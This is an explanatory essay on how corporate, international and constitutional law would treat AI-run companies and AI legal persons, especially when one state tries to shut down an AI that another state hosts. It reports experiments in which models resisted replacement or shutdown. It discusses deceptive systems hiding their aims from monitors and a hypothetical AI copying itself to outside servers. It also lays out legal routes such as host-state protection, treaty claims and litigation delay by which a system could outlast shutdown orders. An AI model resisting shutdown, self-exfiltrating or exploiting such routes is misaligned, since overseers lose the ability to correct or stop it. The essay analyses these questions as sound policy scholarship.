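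Thomas Burri, a law professor at the University of St Gallen in Switzerland, applied these cases to AI in *Free Movement of Algorithms* (2017). He argued that once an AI has legal personality in one EU member state, all the others must recognise it. He had in mind companies built by Bayern's method. He was much more doubtful about the European Parliament's "electronic persons", because the EU probably lacked the power to create them and its members were unlikely to agree.

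Burri accepts one ground for restricting such companies. Criminal law may not be fully enforceable against a company that no human controls, so a member state may act to ensure that somebody can be prosecuted. In a summary under the same title, Burri (2018) suggests that the state could require the company to name a responsible human on its letterhead or in a register. He thinks refusing to recognise the company would be unlawful, partly because it would not help enforce the law.

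If Burri is right, one permissive EU member state could open a market of about 450 million people to AI-run companies, and the other 26 governments could not keep those companies out by refusing to recognize them as legal entities.

Some later rulings support him. In *Polbud* (2017), the court allowed a Polish company to become a Luxembourg company by moving only its registered office, even if it did no business in Luxembourg. In *Edil Work 2* (2024), it rejected an Italian rule that applied Italian law to the management of a Luxembourg company whose main business was in Italy. A member state that imposed its own rules on who may manage a foreign company would face the same objection.

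But Burri's argument works only if a member state's law allows such a company. Under *Cartesio* (2008), each member state decides what a company must do to exist under its law, so none has to permit companies without humans. Germany, for example, requires the managing director of a GmbH, its ordinary private company, to be human. No member state is publicly known to have registered a company without humans. An American LLC has no freedom of establishment, but an AI-run LLC could own a European subsidiary with a nominee director, and the subsidiary would have that freedom.

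It is also uncertain whether the treaty covers a company with no humans at all. The treaty excludes "non-profit-making" bodies, and a government could argue that a company without owners is one because nobody receives its profits. The company could answer that it sells things, and the court has usually interpreted economic freedoms broadly. People owned and ran the companies in all three leading cases, so the court had no reason to consider this question.

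Burri's account of what governments may do seems too narrow. *Centros* distinguishes rules on forming a company from rules on carrying on a trade. A member state that licenses financial advisers can require a licence from a foreign company as well. A national rule that makes establishment less attractive is still lawful if it

- applies without discrimination
- serves a pressing public interest
- is suitable for achieving its aim
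- goes no further than necessary.

A rule requiring an AI that sells medical advice to have a doctor check it could plausibly meet all four conditions, even if humans controlled the company. Member states can also punish fraud by foreign companies and the people behind them.

*End of the Real Seat Theory*, a case note on *Überseering*, left open how far recognition would extend into other parts of company law. The court partly answered this in *Kornhaas* (2015), where the director of an English company operating in Germany had paid out about €110,000 after the company became insolvent. The court allowed Germany to hold her personally liable under German law, so recognition of the company did not protect the person running it. An AI manager would have no personal assets to pay with, which gives states a practical reason to insist on Burri's named human.

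That requirement could be hard to meet, because a company designed to have no human in charge would have to find someone willing to risk prosecution for decisions they didn't make. If it found nobody, then on Burri's reasoning other member states would still have to treat it as existing, but they could penalise it for breaking the rule.

### Could Utah or Idaho refuse a Delaware company?

The American states reach a similar position through the *internal affairs doctrine*, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its managers and its owners. The Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that a company could otherwise face conflicting demands from several states. Delaware law therefore normally determines whether an AI may manage a Delaware company, even if the company does all its business in Utah.

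Utah and Idaho have both passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Those laws probably wouldn't keep out a company formed under Delaware's draft, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI agent that manages it. *Company Incorporations in the EU* (2005) calls Delaware the winner of the competition among American states for incorporations, so other states would be breaking a long habit if they refused to deal with unusual Delaware companies.

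A company from another state usually has to register before it opens an office or hires staff. Under the LLC laws of Utah and Idaho, officials cannot refuse to register it merely because the law that formed it differs from their own. But registration doesn't give it powers that a local company lacks. Utah could argue that management by software is such a power. The company would answer that the choice of manager is an internal affair, and would probably have the better argument under the present statutes.

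A company that only sells over the internet may not need to register, because purely interstate business generally doesn't require it. If it should have registered and didn't, it typically owes penalties and can't sue in the state's courts until it does, but its contracts remain valid. Registering can also expose a company to more lawsuits. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat registration as consent to being sued there over events anywhere.

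The legislatures of Utah and Idaho could change their registration laws to exclude AI-run companies. The Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate trade, so a law that excluded AI-run companies from Delaware but allowed local ones would almost certainly fail. A law that treated both alike would have a much better chance. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Utah could similarly require any company selling certain services in the state to have a responsible human, while Delaware law would still determine whether the company exists.

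### Recognition is not immunity

A recognised company still has to obey local law, so an AI-run company couldn't defend itself against a French privacy regulator by pointing out that its home state allows what it did.

Recognition gives a company access to the courts. Without it, Überseering could be sued in Germany but couldn't sue there. A recognised AI-run company could challenge a ban in the courts of the country that imposed it, and might persuade a judge to suspend the ban until the case was decided. If the model is somebody's property, its owner would have to bring that challenge. Suing in its own name is therefore an advantage for a company that has no owner, or whose owner doesn't want to appear in court, though a court in the objecting state would still make the final decision.

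### A company in A, computers in B and customers in C

Suppose a company registered in state A sells investment advice that an AI model produces. The model runs on rented computers in state B, and all the customers live in state C. C's financial regulator decides the advice is dangerous and orders the company to stop. The company ignores the order.

C is entitled to make the order because the advice affects people on its territory, even if it fully recognises the company. What it can do next depends on where the people, money and machines are.

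| What C wants to do | Can C do it alone? | Whose help might it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sales to its residents | Mostly. It can block the website, remove the app from local app stores and forbid local banks to make payments. | Nobody's, but some customers will get round the block. |
| Collect a fine | Only from money or property in C, including fees that customers still owe. | The states where the company keeps its money |
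| Prosecute a human behind the company | Only if the person is in C or travels there | The state where the person lives |
| Dissolve the company | No | A |
| Seize or switch off the computers | No | B |
| Delete the weights | Only copies in C | Every state where somebody has a copy |

A large market gives C a lot of power even without help. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge ordered the country's internet providers to block X, Elon Musk's social network, after it refused to remove some accounts and failed to appoint a legal representative in Brazil. The authorities also took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, which Musk also controls. By October, X had appointed a representative and paid its fines, and the block ended. X had wanted to keep its users in Brazil, who numbered about 20 million. An AI-run company that earned most of its income in C would have the same reason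 to give in.

A company that doesn't need C's customers is harder for C to pressure. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from photographs it collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. It had no office in those countries and, as far as is known, has not paid the fines.

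Courts will often enforce an ordinary foreign judgment for damages, but most refuse to collect another state's fines and taxes or carry out its regulatory orders. So if a customer in C lost $50,000 on the advice and won a case against the company, a court in A might well help the customer recover the money. The same court could refuse to enforce a $5 million fine that C's regulator imposed over the same advice. C would then have to ask A's government for help, which A could decline.

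B matters most if C wants to stop the model itself. Dissolving the company in A would eventually cancel its contracts, but the computers would keep running until somebody stopped paying for them or switched them off. C might not need the help of B's government. If the computers belonged to a large cloud provider that also did business in C, C could threaten that business unless the provider dropped the company as a customer. That would be much less effective if the company owned the computers in B.

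The location of the computers affects the answer more than the company's place of registration does. If the company moved the computers to C to give its customers faster service, C's police could seize them under a local warrant, and the company's incorporation in A would not prevent this. If the company kept them in B but moved its registration from A to another state, C would have to ask a different government to dissolve the company, but would still need B's help to reach the computers.

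Someone could also download a model with freely available weights and run it at home in C. Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model without dealing with DeepSeek.

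## What could a host state do to protect an AI from another government?

A host state could bring a legal claim against the objecting state, enable a company to bring one, or refuse to cooperate. The legal claims require a person or company with the host state's nationality, but an ordinary company that owns the AI is usually enough. Refusing to cooperate requires only a willing government, and is probably the strongest protection available if the model runs on servers in the host state.

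### Diplomatic protection

Liechtenstein's claim on Nottebohm's behalf was an attempt at *diplomatic protection*, in which a state demands redress from another state for illegal harm to one of its own nationals. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006), diplomatic protection can take any peaceful form, from a letter of protest to a lawsuit between the two states, and it covers companies as well as human beings.

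An AI system might qualify too. The Commission accepts that a legal system can give personality to "whatever object or association it pleases", and it applies the rules for companies to other legal persons as far as those rules fit. Its examples include charitable foundations, which have no members. A host state that had made an AI system a legal person could argue that the system resembles a foundation, but no state is known to have tried this.

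The leading case on companies is *Barcelona Traction*, which concerned a Canadian company whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business passed to new owners. Belgium sued Spain because Belgians held most of the shares (88%, by Belgium's count). The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1970, by fifteen votes to one according to a summary from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The court held that only the company's national state could claim, because Spain's measures had targeted the company. That state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office.

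Canada had protested to Spain for several years and then stopped, for reasons it never fully explained. The court held that Canada was free to stop, because a state is the "sole judge" of whether to protect its national and for how long. An AI-run company would be in the same position. If the host government chose not to protect it, for example to secure a trade deal, the company would have no remedy in international law.

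The company might need only a fairly weak link to the host state. The court found no generally accepted "genuine connection" test for companies, although it stressed that Barcelona Traction had been in Canada for over fifty years. The Commission later proposed an exception under which the state of registration would lose its right to claim if nationals of another state control the company, it does no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in another state.

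A shell company with American owners, managers and money would therefore count as American. No nationals of any state control Bayern's memberless company, so on a literal reading the exception could never apply to it and the host state would keep its right to bring a claim. An international court might not accept this, since the court in *Barcelona Traction* said that judges may look behind a company when someone misuses its legal personality.

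The host state would also have to clear several other hurdles:

- **A breach of international law.** A state's duties to foreign investors are not absolute. Seizing a company's servers without compensation might be a breach, but a shutdown order under a general safety law, with a right of appeal, probably would not be.
- **Local courts first.** The company must normally have taken its case as far as the objecting state's courts allow.
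- **The right nationality throughout.** The company must have had the host state's nationality when the injury happened and when the host state made its claim. The Commission kept this rule to prevent "nationality shopping", so a company could not find a new protector after receiving a shutdown order.
- **A court that can hear the case.** The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Canada had no such route against Spain.

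The *Barcelona Traction* judgment came 22 years after the company's bankruptcy, and any of today's AI models would be obsolete after a delay that long. In practice, diplomatic protection of an AI-run company would mostly consist of protests, and their effect would depend on how much the other government needed the host state's goodwill.

### Investment treaties and the Philip Morris case

A company covered by an investment treaty doesn't have to wait for its government to act. In these treaties, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. More than 2,000 are in force, and most let an investor sue the other state directly before a panel of arbitrators. Courts in many countries will help a successful investor collect its award, for example from commercial property that the losing state owns abroad.

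Because the right to sue depends on nationality, companies have a reason to choose theirs carefully. The tobacco company Philip Morris did this in a dispute with Australia, which announced on 29 April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packaging. The group's Swiss parent company could not sue under a treaty because Switzerland had none with Australia, according to the legal database Tobacco Control Laws. But Hong Kong had signed one in 1993. On 23 February 2011, the group transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia, according to the law firm Dorsey (2016). Philip Morris Asia started arbitration on 21 November 2011, the day the Australian Parliament passed the packaging law (Williams, 2016, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*).

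Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, denied that it had acquired the Australian business in order to sue. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* records its explanation that the group had been reorganising since 2005 to simplify its structure, save tax and improve cash flow. The company also argued that nobody could have foreseen before May or June 2011 that the dispute was highly probable. Australia replied that the group had not considered moving any of its other high-earning Asian businesses, and that Philip Morris Asia passed all the Australian dividends on to a Dutch company.

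In December 2015, the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. They found that the group had reorganised mainly or only to gain the treaty's protection, when there was already a reasonable prospect of a dispute, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's official case page, *Philip Morris Asia Limited (Hong Kong) v. The Commonwealth of Australia*. The arbitrators did not have to decide whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

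The tactic might have worked if Philip Morris had reorganised before any claim was contemplated (Conventus Law, 2016). An AI developer that moved its ownership to a host state years before any government threatened its model would therefore have a much better case than one that moved after a regulator's first warning.

A company can also benefit from bringing a claim that it loses. Australia spent four years on preliminary questions, and New Zealand delayed a similar packaging law it had planned while the challenges to Australia's law were pending.

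### Could a company sue over a shutdown order?

A company that owned or used the AI could bring a claim under an investment treaty if it had an investment in the objecting state, such as a data centre or a subsidiary. Selling to customers there over the internet might not be enough. The company would argue that the state's order against the AI had made its investment worthless and so amounted to expropriation, or that the state had acted arbitrarily. The AI would not need to be a legal person, because the company would be the investor. Many treaties define a corporate investor by its place of registration, so even a company without human owners might qualify.

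The objecting state would have several possible defences. In 2016 another panel of arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules, partly because genuine, non-discriminatory measures to protect public health are not expropriation. A government could defend an AI safety order on the same grounds if it had evidence of danger and applied the same standard to local companies. Some treaties also let each state take any measure that it considers necessary for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators little to review. Others let a state deny protection to a shell company that is owned by outsiders and does no real business in its home state. This kind of arbitration is largely unavailable between EU member states, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* (2018) that it is incompatible with EU law.

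Governments can also write new exceptions into treaties. The trans-Pacific trade agreement that took effect in 2018 lets its members block investors' claims over tobacco control, and a future treaty could treat AI shutdown orders the same way.

If the company won anyway, the arbitrators would normally award money. A government that shut down a $2 billion data centre without a good reason, for example, might have to pay the owner $2 billion, but it could leave the machines switched off. A rich government that thought the system was really dangerous would probably pay, while a poorer one might withdraw the shutdown order to avoid the case.

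### Refusing to cooperate

The host can refuse to help the objecting state reach computers on the host's territory. No general rule of international law requires a state to enforce a foreign shutdown order, search a data centre for another government or hand over a model's weights.

Treaties on criminal cooperation do create some duties. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), for example, requires its members to help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence. But members can refuse requests they think would harm their sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The duty to help also concerns evidence, so it doesn't oblige anyone to delete a working model.

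None of this depends on the AI having legal status, though legal status would give the host state a better excuse. If its law gave the AI a right to continued existence, officials could tell the objecting state that their own courts would not let them delete it. An export control could serve the same purpose without personhood, because officials could say that handing over the weights would be illegal. The United States created the first export control on advanced model weights under President Biden and withdrew it in May 2025 (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*).

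International law limits what a host state may ignore. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines, even if it had not laid them, and should have warned the ships. It said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A host state may have looser rules than its neighbours on what an AI can sell, but it would be in a much weaker position if it knew that an AI on its territory was breaking into foreign hospitals' computers and did nothing.

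### Why asylum and extradition fit software badly

*Extradition* is the handover of a person to another state for trial or punishment, usually under a treaty. Some countries, including France and Brazil, refuse to extradite most or all of their own citizens, so citizenship can protect a human being. It would protect software much less, because the objecting state would want to stop the AI rather than put it on trial, and handing over a copy of the weights would not stop any remaining copies. Extradition matters more for the people behind the system, such as its engineers or a company's nominee director, whom a host state could refuse to extradite whatever the AI's own status.

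*Asylum* protects people from persecution. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. States must not send refugees back to a place where they face such a threat. To apply this to an AI, a state would have to decide which country the AI came from, whether it had left if copies of it still ran there, and whether a shutdown could count as persecution. Even if the AI were human, most safety orders would not make it a refugee, because they are based on what a system does, not on its opinions.

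A host state could pass an "AI asylum" law. The law would bind that state's officials, but other governments could ignore it because refugee law was written for human beings.

A host state can withdraw its protection, as Ecuador did from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Ecuador sheltered him in its London embassy from 2012, made him a citizen in December 2017 and tried to have him accepted as a diplomat, but Britain refused. In April 2019 the president whose government had made him a citizen ended his asylum and let British police into the embassy to arrest him. Until then, the rule that police may not enter an embassy without permission had protected him far more than his citizenship had. That rule would also protect a server in an embassy, whether or not the AI on it was a legal person.

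### Why a host state might do it, and what it would risk

A small state might protect an AI for money. The income from company registrations that LoPucki describes would be one incentive, and a data centre would also bring investment, construction work and taxes.

A host state might be more interested in the system's capabilities. Kurosaki cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities independent of foreign control. A government that could not train a leading model itself might welcome one that another state wanted to shut down. But it would want to control the model, and giving the model rights against the host government would make that harder. Such a state would benefit more from holding the model's weights than from making it a citizen.

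Defending a digital industry against a much larger country can be hard, as the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda found. It licensed gambling websites that served many American customers. When the United States restricted them, Antigua took the dispute to the World Trade Organization and won on important points in 2005. In 2007, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, although it had asked for $3.4 billion. The United States did not lift its restrictions.

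Some states with convenient company registers are unusually dependent on other states. The Marshall Islands, for example, uses the US dollar and relies on the United States for its defence, so it could hardly protect an AI-run company from the US government for long. A large power such as China could resist much more pressure, but it would have less need to attract companies with unusual legal statuses.

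The host would also take on the danger that worried the objecting state. If the system was hard to control, it might damage the host's own networks first.

### Sanctions, chips and cloud services

An objecting state can respond without proving that the host has broken any law. It can expel diplomats, cut aid or restrict trade where no treaty prevents it. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts *retorsion*. If the host has broken international law, the objecting state can also take *countermeasures*, steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending some of its own treaty obligations towards the host.

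Financial sanctions could hurt an AI-run company badly, because banks that need access to dollars usually refuse to deal with anyone on the US sanctions list. Legal status might make an AI easier to sanction. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hid the origin of cryptocurrency and that North Korean hackers had used. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block the programs that nobody could change, because nobody could own them and they were therefore not property. An AI-run company has a name, a registration number and property, which makes it a much more conventional target.

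Hardware is another weak point for the host state. Running a leading model for many users takes large numbers of specialised chips. A few companies design and make most of these chips, and American firms dominate the cloud business. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Similar restrictions on a small host state would stop it from expanding its data centres, but it could still use the chips it already had, and a small model can run on very little hardware.

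### Acting on the host state's territory

If pressure failed, the objecting state might try to break into the host's computers and delete the model. Governments disagree about when such an intrusion is illegal, and Kurosaki describes three camps.

France and the African Union hold that a state violates another state's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer systems in that state's territory without authorisation. Most Western states require more, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The United States has avoided taking a clear position.

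Kurosaki writes about the theft and sabotage of national AI systems, but the same disagreement would affect an attempt to delete a protected one. Secretly copying the weights would be illegal in the first camp's view, but probably not in the second's. Deleting them would probably be illegal in both camps' view, because the system would stop working. Under Britain's approach, the host would have to show that the deletion coerced it over a decision it was entitled to make. The host might have a case if its government had formally decided to protect the system.

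An objecting state with a strong case might defend the intrusion as a countermeasure. It would have to show that the host had first broken international law, for example by knowingly letting the AI attack other countries. It could also plead *necessity*, which requires a grave and imminent peril, but Kurosaki calls this defense narrow and contested.

Bombing the data centre would be much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids using force on another state's territory unless that state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state using force is defending itself against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, though many others reject this doctrine. The United States relied on it when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

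In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova fears that AI weapons would make the "unwilling or unable" doctrine much easier to abuse. A poor country might be unable to stop a group on its territory from using AI, and a stronger country could treat that inability as permission to attack. She would therefore drop the word "unable". This change would protect a country that lacked the means to stop an AI system, but not a host state that chose to shelter one. Even against such a host, the doctrine would permit force only if the system had carried out or threatened something serious enough to count as an armed attack, so ignoring a foreign regulator would not qualify.

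The objecting state would also need to know who was behind an attack. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, identifies working out who was responsible as a key need that would shape the international response. That would be harder if an AI system had legal status in one state, a developer in another and servers in a third, because the system itself, its developer or the host government could be behind the attack.

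An objecting state would have worse options against a system that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND paper, examines three extreme responses to a catastrophic threat from such a system: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and the use of specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' summary of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none would be reliable, and all could do enormous damage to everyone else. An objecting state therefore has a strong reason to act while the system still runs in only a few places, which is also when one host state's refusal would matter most.

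## Would legal rights make it unlawful to switch an AI off?

If an AI system had a right to exist, its lawyers could argue in a government's own courts that switching it off was illegal, even if the government could reach the system's computers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a good reason not to give AI systems rights.

### Bengio's case against rights

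Bengio said of AI systems in a December 2025 interview with the Guardian that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compared them to aliens who turn out to have bad intentions, and asked whether people would give the aliens citizenship or defend their own lives. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, a blog post from the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, quotes and responds to his remark about shutdown.

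His concern comes partly from experiments in 2024 and 2025 in which leading models tried to stop humans from replacing them or shutting them down. He describes some of these experiments in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*.

Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino developed the argument in *Science* in September 2025. A commentary, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, quotes the main passages. They argue that an intelligent system that wanted to survive would expect humans to try to switch it off, so it would have a reason to control them or get rid of them. Safety might then require shutting down a whole class of systems, but a right to survival would make it harder for governments to do that lawfully. Bengio and Elmoznino point out that nuclear disarmament is already difficult, although nobody claims that the bombs have a right to exist.

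The argument holds even if the AI would lose in court. Today a developer can switch off a model because it behaves oddly, or to save money. If the model had a right to exist, somebody would have to justify switching it off with evidence, and evidence about a model's goals is poor. Leaving a dangerous system running would also be a much worse mistake than switching off a harmless one, because it could kill many people, while the other mistake would only lose the system's work.

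Limited rights might not avoid the problem. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends rights for some future AI systems, accepts in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would hamper shutdown, testing and confinement. Rights could also be hard to take back once granted, especially if AI systems campaign for them, as Hoel (2026) expects in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*.

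Bengio and Elmoznino would avoid the dilemma by building AI systems that seem and work more like tools than conscious agents. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend minimizing AI systems' capacity for consciousness and keeping every system under human control.

### Suspension is not deletion

Alexander and Simon ask what the law should do if an AI system qualifies as a natural person. Possible criteria they give include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises. They don't argue for building AI systems that deserve rights, and they describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban on such systems fails.

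They assume that such a system would have a *right to continuity of existence*, the counterpart of a human's right to life. This right would protect the system against permanent deletion and against losing its memory or its single identity. A suspension that saves the system's weights and current state would cause none of these harms. It would restrict only the system's right to liberty, which is weaker. States routinely restrict human liberty, for example by quarantining people with dangerous infections or holding suspects before trial.

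A person in prison loses part of their life. A suspended AI system would experience nothing and would not age, so Alexander and Simon think suspension would harm it less than prison harms a person.

They combine this with the principle of *proportionality*, under which a state may restrict a right only as far as it needs to for a legitimate aim. If suspending a system removes the danger, deleting it goes further than necessary. The law would therefore allow an off-switch in almost every case that matters for safety, but would often forbid a "kill-switch" that destroys the system. The commentary on Bengio and Elmoznino compares this to the case of a person with a dangerous disease, whom nobody may kill if there is a non-lethal way to protect others. But it adds that respecting this limit could leave less margin for error on safety, which is a further reason not to create such systems.

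Suspension can still harm a system with a deadline, and it would amount to deletion if nobody ever restarted the system. Alexander and Simon therefore want regular reviews, at which the government might have to show that no available retraining would make the system safe.

Storage seems feasible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A system with a right to continuity would also need its memories and current state to survive, which the promise doesn't cover.

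Storing a dangerous system instead of deleting it also leaves a risk that someone could steal the weights or restart the system. Alexander and Simon accept that a "modicum of risk" would remain. For a system that could help people make a biological weapon, even a small chance of theft might be too high, and a government could argue that only deletion was adequate.

They also suggest that systems nobody can align with human values probably wouldn't qualify as natural persons, so the most dangerous ones would not have the right. This helps only if officials can recognise such systems. A system that hid its aims could pass the tests and acquire the right before anyone discovered the danger.

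### Suspend first, hold the hearing afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". *Due process* means fair procedure, such as notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them before an impartial decision-maker. Alexander and Simon think the existing American rules for how much procedure a person is owed would roughly fit an AI system too.

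The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when officials decided he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he could respond in writing beforehand, have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won. It told courts to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
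- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Suppose that American law recognised an AI system as a natural person, and that one night a monitoring program detected it copying itself to outside servers. A federal agency suspends it within seconds and saves its weights and state. Later, the agency asks for permission to delete it. The test would probably work out as follows:

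| | Emergency suspension | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's interest** | Its liberty, for a few days at first | Its existence |
| **Risk of a mistake** | Possibly high, but a prompt hearing can correct most of the harm | Nobody can correct a mistake, so extra safeguards are worth a lot |
| **The government's interest** | Very strong, because advance notice would give the system time to escape | Much weaker if it can store the suspended system securely |
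| **Likely result** | Suspend at once and hold a hearing soon afterwards | Hold a full trial first, if the law allows deletion at all |

American courts have allowed governments to act against property first and hear the owner later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten before the owner had a hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it upheld a law that allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines immediately, because the operators could challenge the order soon afterwards.

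Alexander and Simon outline how the hearing might work. A board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restart the system or keep it suspended. Because the system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it, as an agent does for an incapacitated human. The board could order retraining, and the system could appeal. If the system had already done serious harm, it would get a criminal trial with a higher burden of proof. Deletion would then be equivalent to a death penalty, which many countries forbid.

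Keeping the system switched off after the emergency would be harder. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state may commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a suspended system would try to kill thousands of people if restarted. Most people would want it to stay off, but the government could hardly claim to have clear and convincing evidence that it would attack anyone.

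A legislature could solve this by defining a dangerous system as one with, say, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The government would then have to prove only the risk. But that is a much lower threshold than the law normally applies to humans, and a court might reject it for a natural person. Alexander and Simon think predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their proposal. Bengio's objection is most convincing here, because a government that could easily win the emergency hearing might lose the later one.

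### Switching off an AI-run company

The question is simpler if the legal person is a company, although Alexander and Simon slightly overstate how freely a state can dissolve one. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a college's charter, and states have since reserved the power to change or repeal the charters they grant. But officials still usually need a legal ground, and often a court order, to dissolve a company. Companies are also entitled to due process before a government takes their property.

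In his reply to Harari, Milei also mentioned disabling and decertifying AI entities, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Powers like these work at very different speeds, and some don't affect the software.

If an AI-run company controlled pumps for several American water suppliers and its model started making changes that could contaminate the water, the fastest remedy would probably be an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. If waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, a federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the company first. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Before issuing a longer injunction, the judge must give the company a chance to argue against it.

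An injunction can also bind anyone who knows about it and helps the company disobey, which could include the cloud provider that runs the model. This matters if the company has no human director, since a judge can't jail an AI manager for ignoring the order.

Officials could also suspend the company's licence, if its business requires one. American federal agencies normally have to warn a licence holder and allow time to fix the problem, but they can act at once if public safety requires it. A company that lost its licence might still be able to control pumps, even though it no longer had the right to.

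Dissolving the company would be the slowest remedy, and a rented model or copies on other computers could keep running afterward. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for at least three years to settle its debts and lawsuits. If the company owned a copy of the weights, whoever wound it up would normally sell that copy along with its other assets to pay creditors, so the highest bidder could acquire the dangerous model.

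A court that wanted to stop the model as well as the company would have to order whoever controls the computers to suspend the model, and forbid the sale of its weights. Delaware's draft law on AI companies would partly address this by requiring applicants to swear that they can terminate the AI agent.

Refusing to make AI systems legal persons wouldn't remove every legal obstacle to switching them off either, because their owners already have rights. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the chatbot company Character.AI, sued by a mother over her 14-year-old son's suicide, argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida did not accept this argument when she let the case continue in May 2025, but OpenAI has since raised a free-speech defence in another suicide case. A developer could try a similar argument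 against a shutdown order. It could also claim that the order took its property without due process, as a mine owner could if ordered to close the mine.

### Would lawsuits give a dangerous system time?

For safety, it matters less whether an AI system gets a court hearing than whether the hearing comes before or after officials suspend it. Court cases can take years. If officials need a court's permission first, the system can use that time to hide money or make copies of itself. If they can suspend it first, it stays off while its lawyers argue for a restart.

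Copies could also overwhelm the procedure. If a million copies of a model were separate persons, a fault in their shared weights might entitle each of them to a hearing and regular reviews. If the danger came from the weights, courts could hear the cases together, as they do when thousands of people sue over the same drug. That would be harder if the copies had different memories and only some of them were dangerous.

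A capable AI could do serious damage in minutes, and no court can rule that quickly. Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted AI without personhood monitor AI persons and suspend any that show certain warning signs. AI persons would also have to report dangerous changes in themselves, though a deceptive system might not.

Their example of a trusted monitor is Scientist AI, which Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build. It is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). But by September he was calling for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to an AFP report published by BNN Bloomberg (*‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). Nobody has shown that such a monitor could reliably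 police the strongest systems.

If the monitor failed, legal rights would make little difference. The blog post answering Bengio concedes that the law could do little to stop robots that had decided to kill humans. Alexander and Simon also note that safety researchers worry less about legal permission to use an off-switch than about whether a capable system would let humans use it. Like Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Alexander and Simon expect rights to make such systems more cooperative, but a court order can't guarantee that cooperation.

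Rights are more likely to matter for a system that seems suspicious but hasn't attacked anyone. Officials could still reach it to switch it off, and they would have to decide how much evidence justified keeping it off.

### Copies abroad and rights from another state

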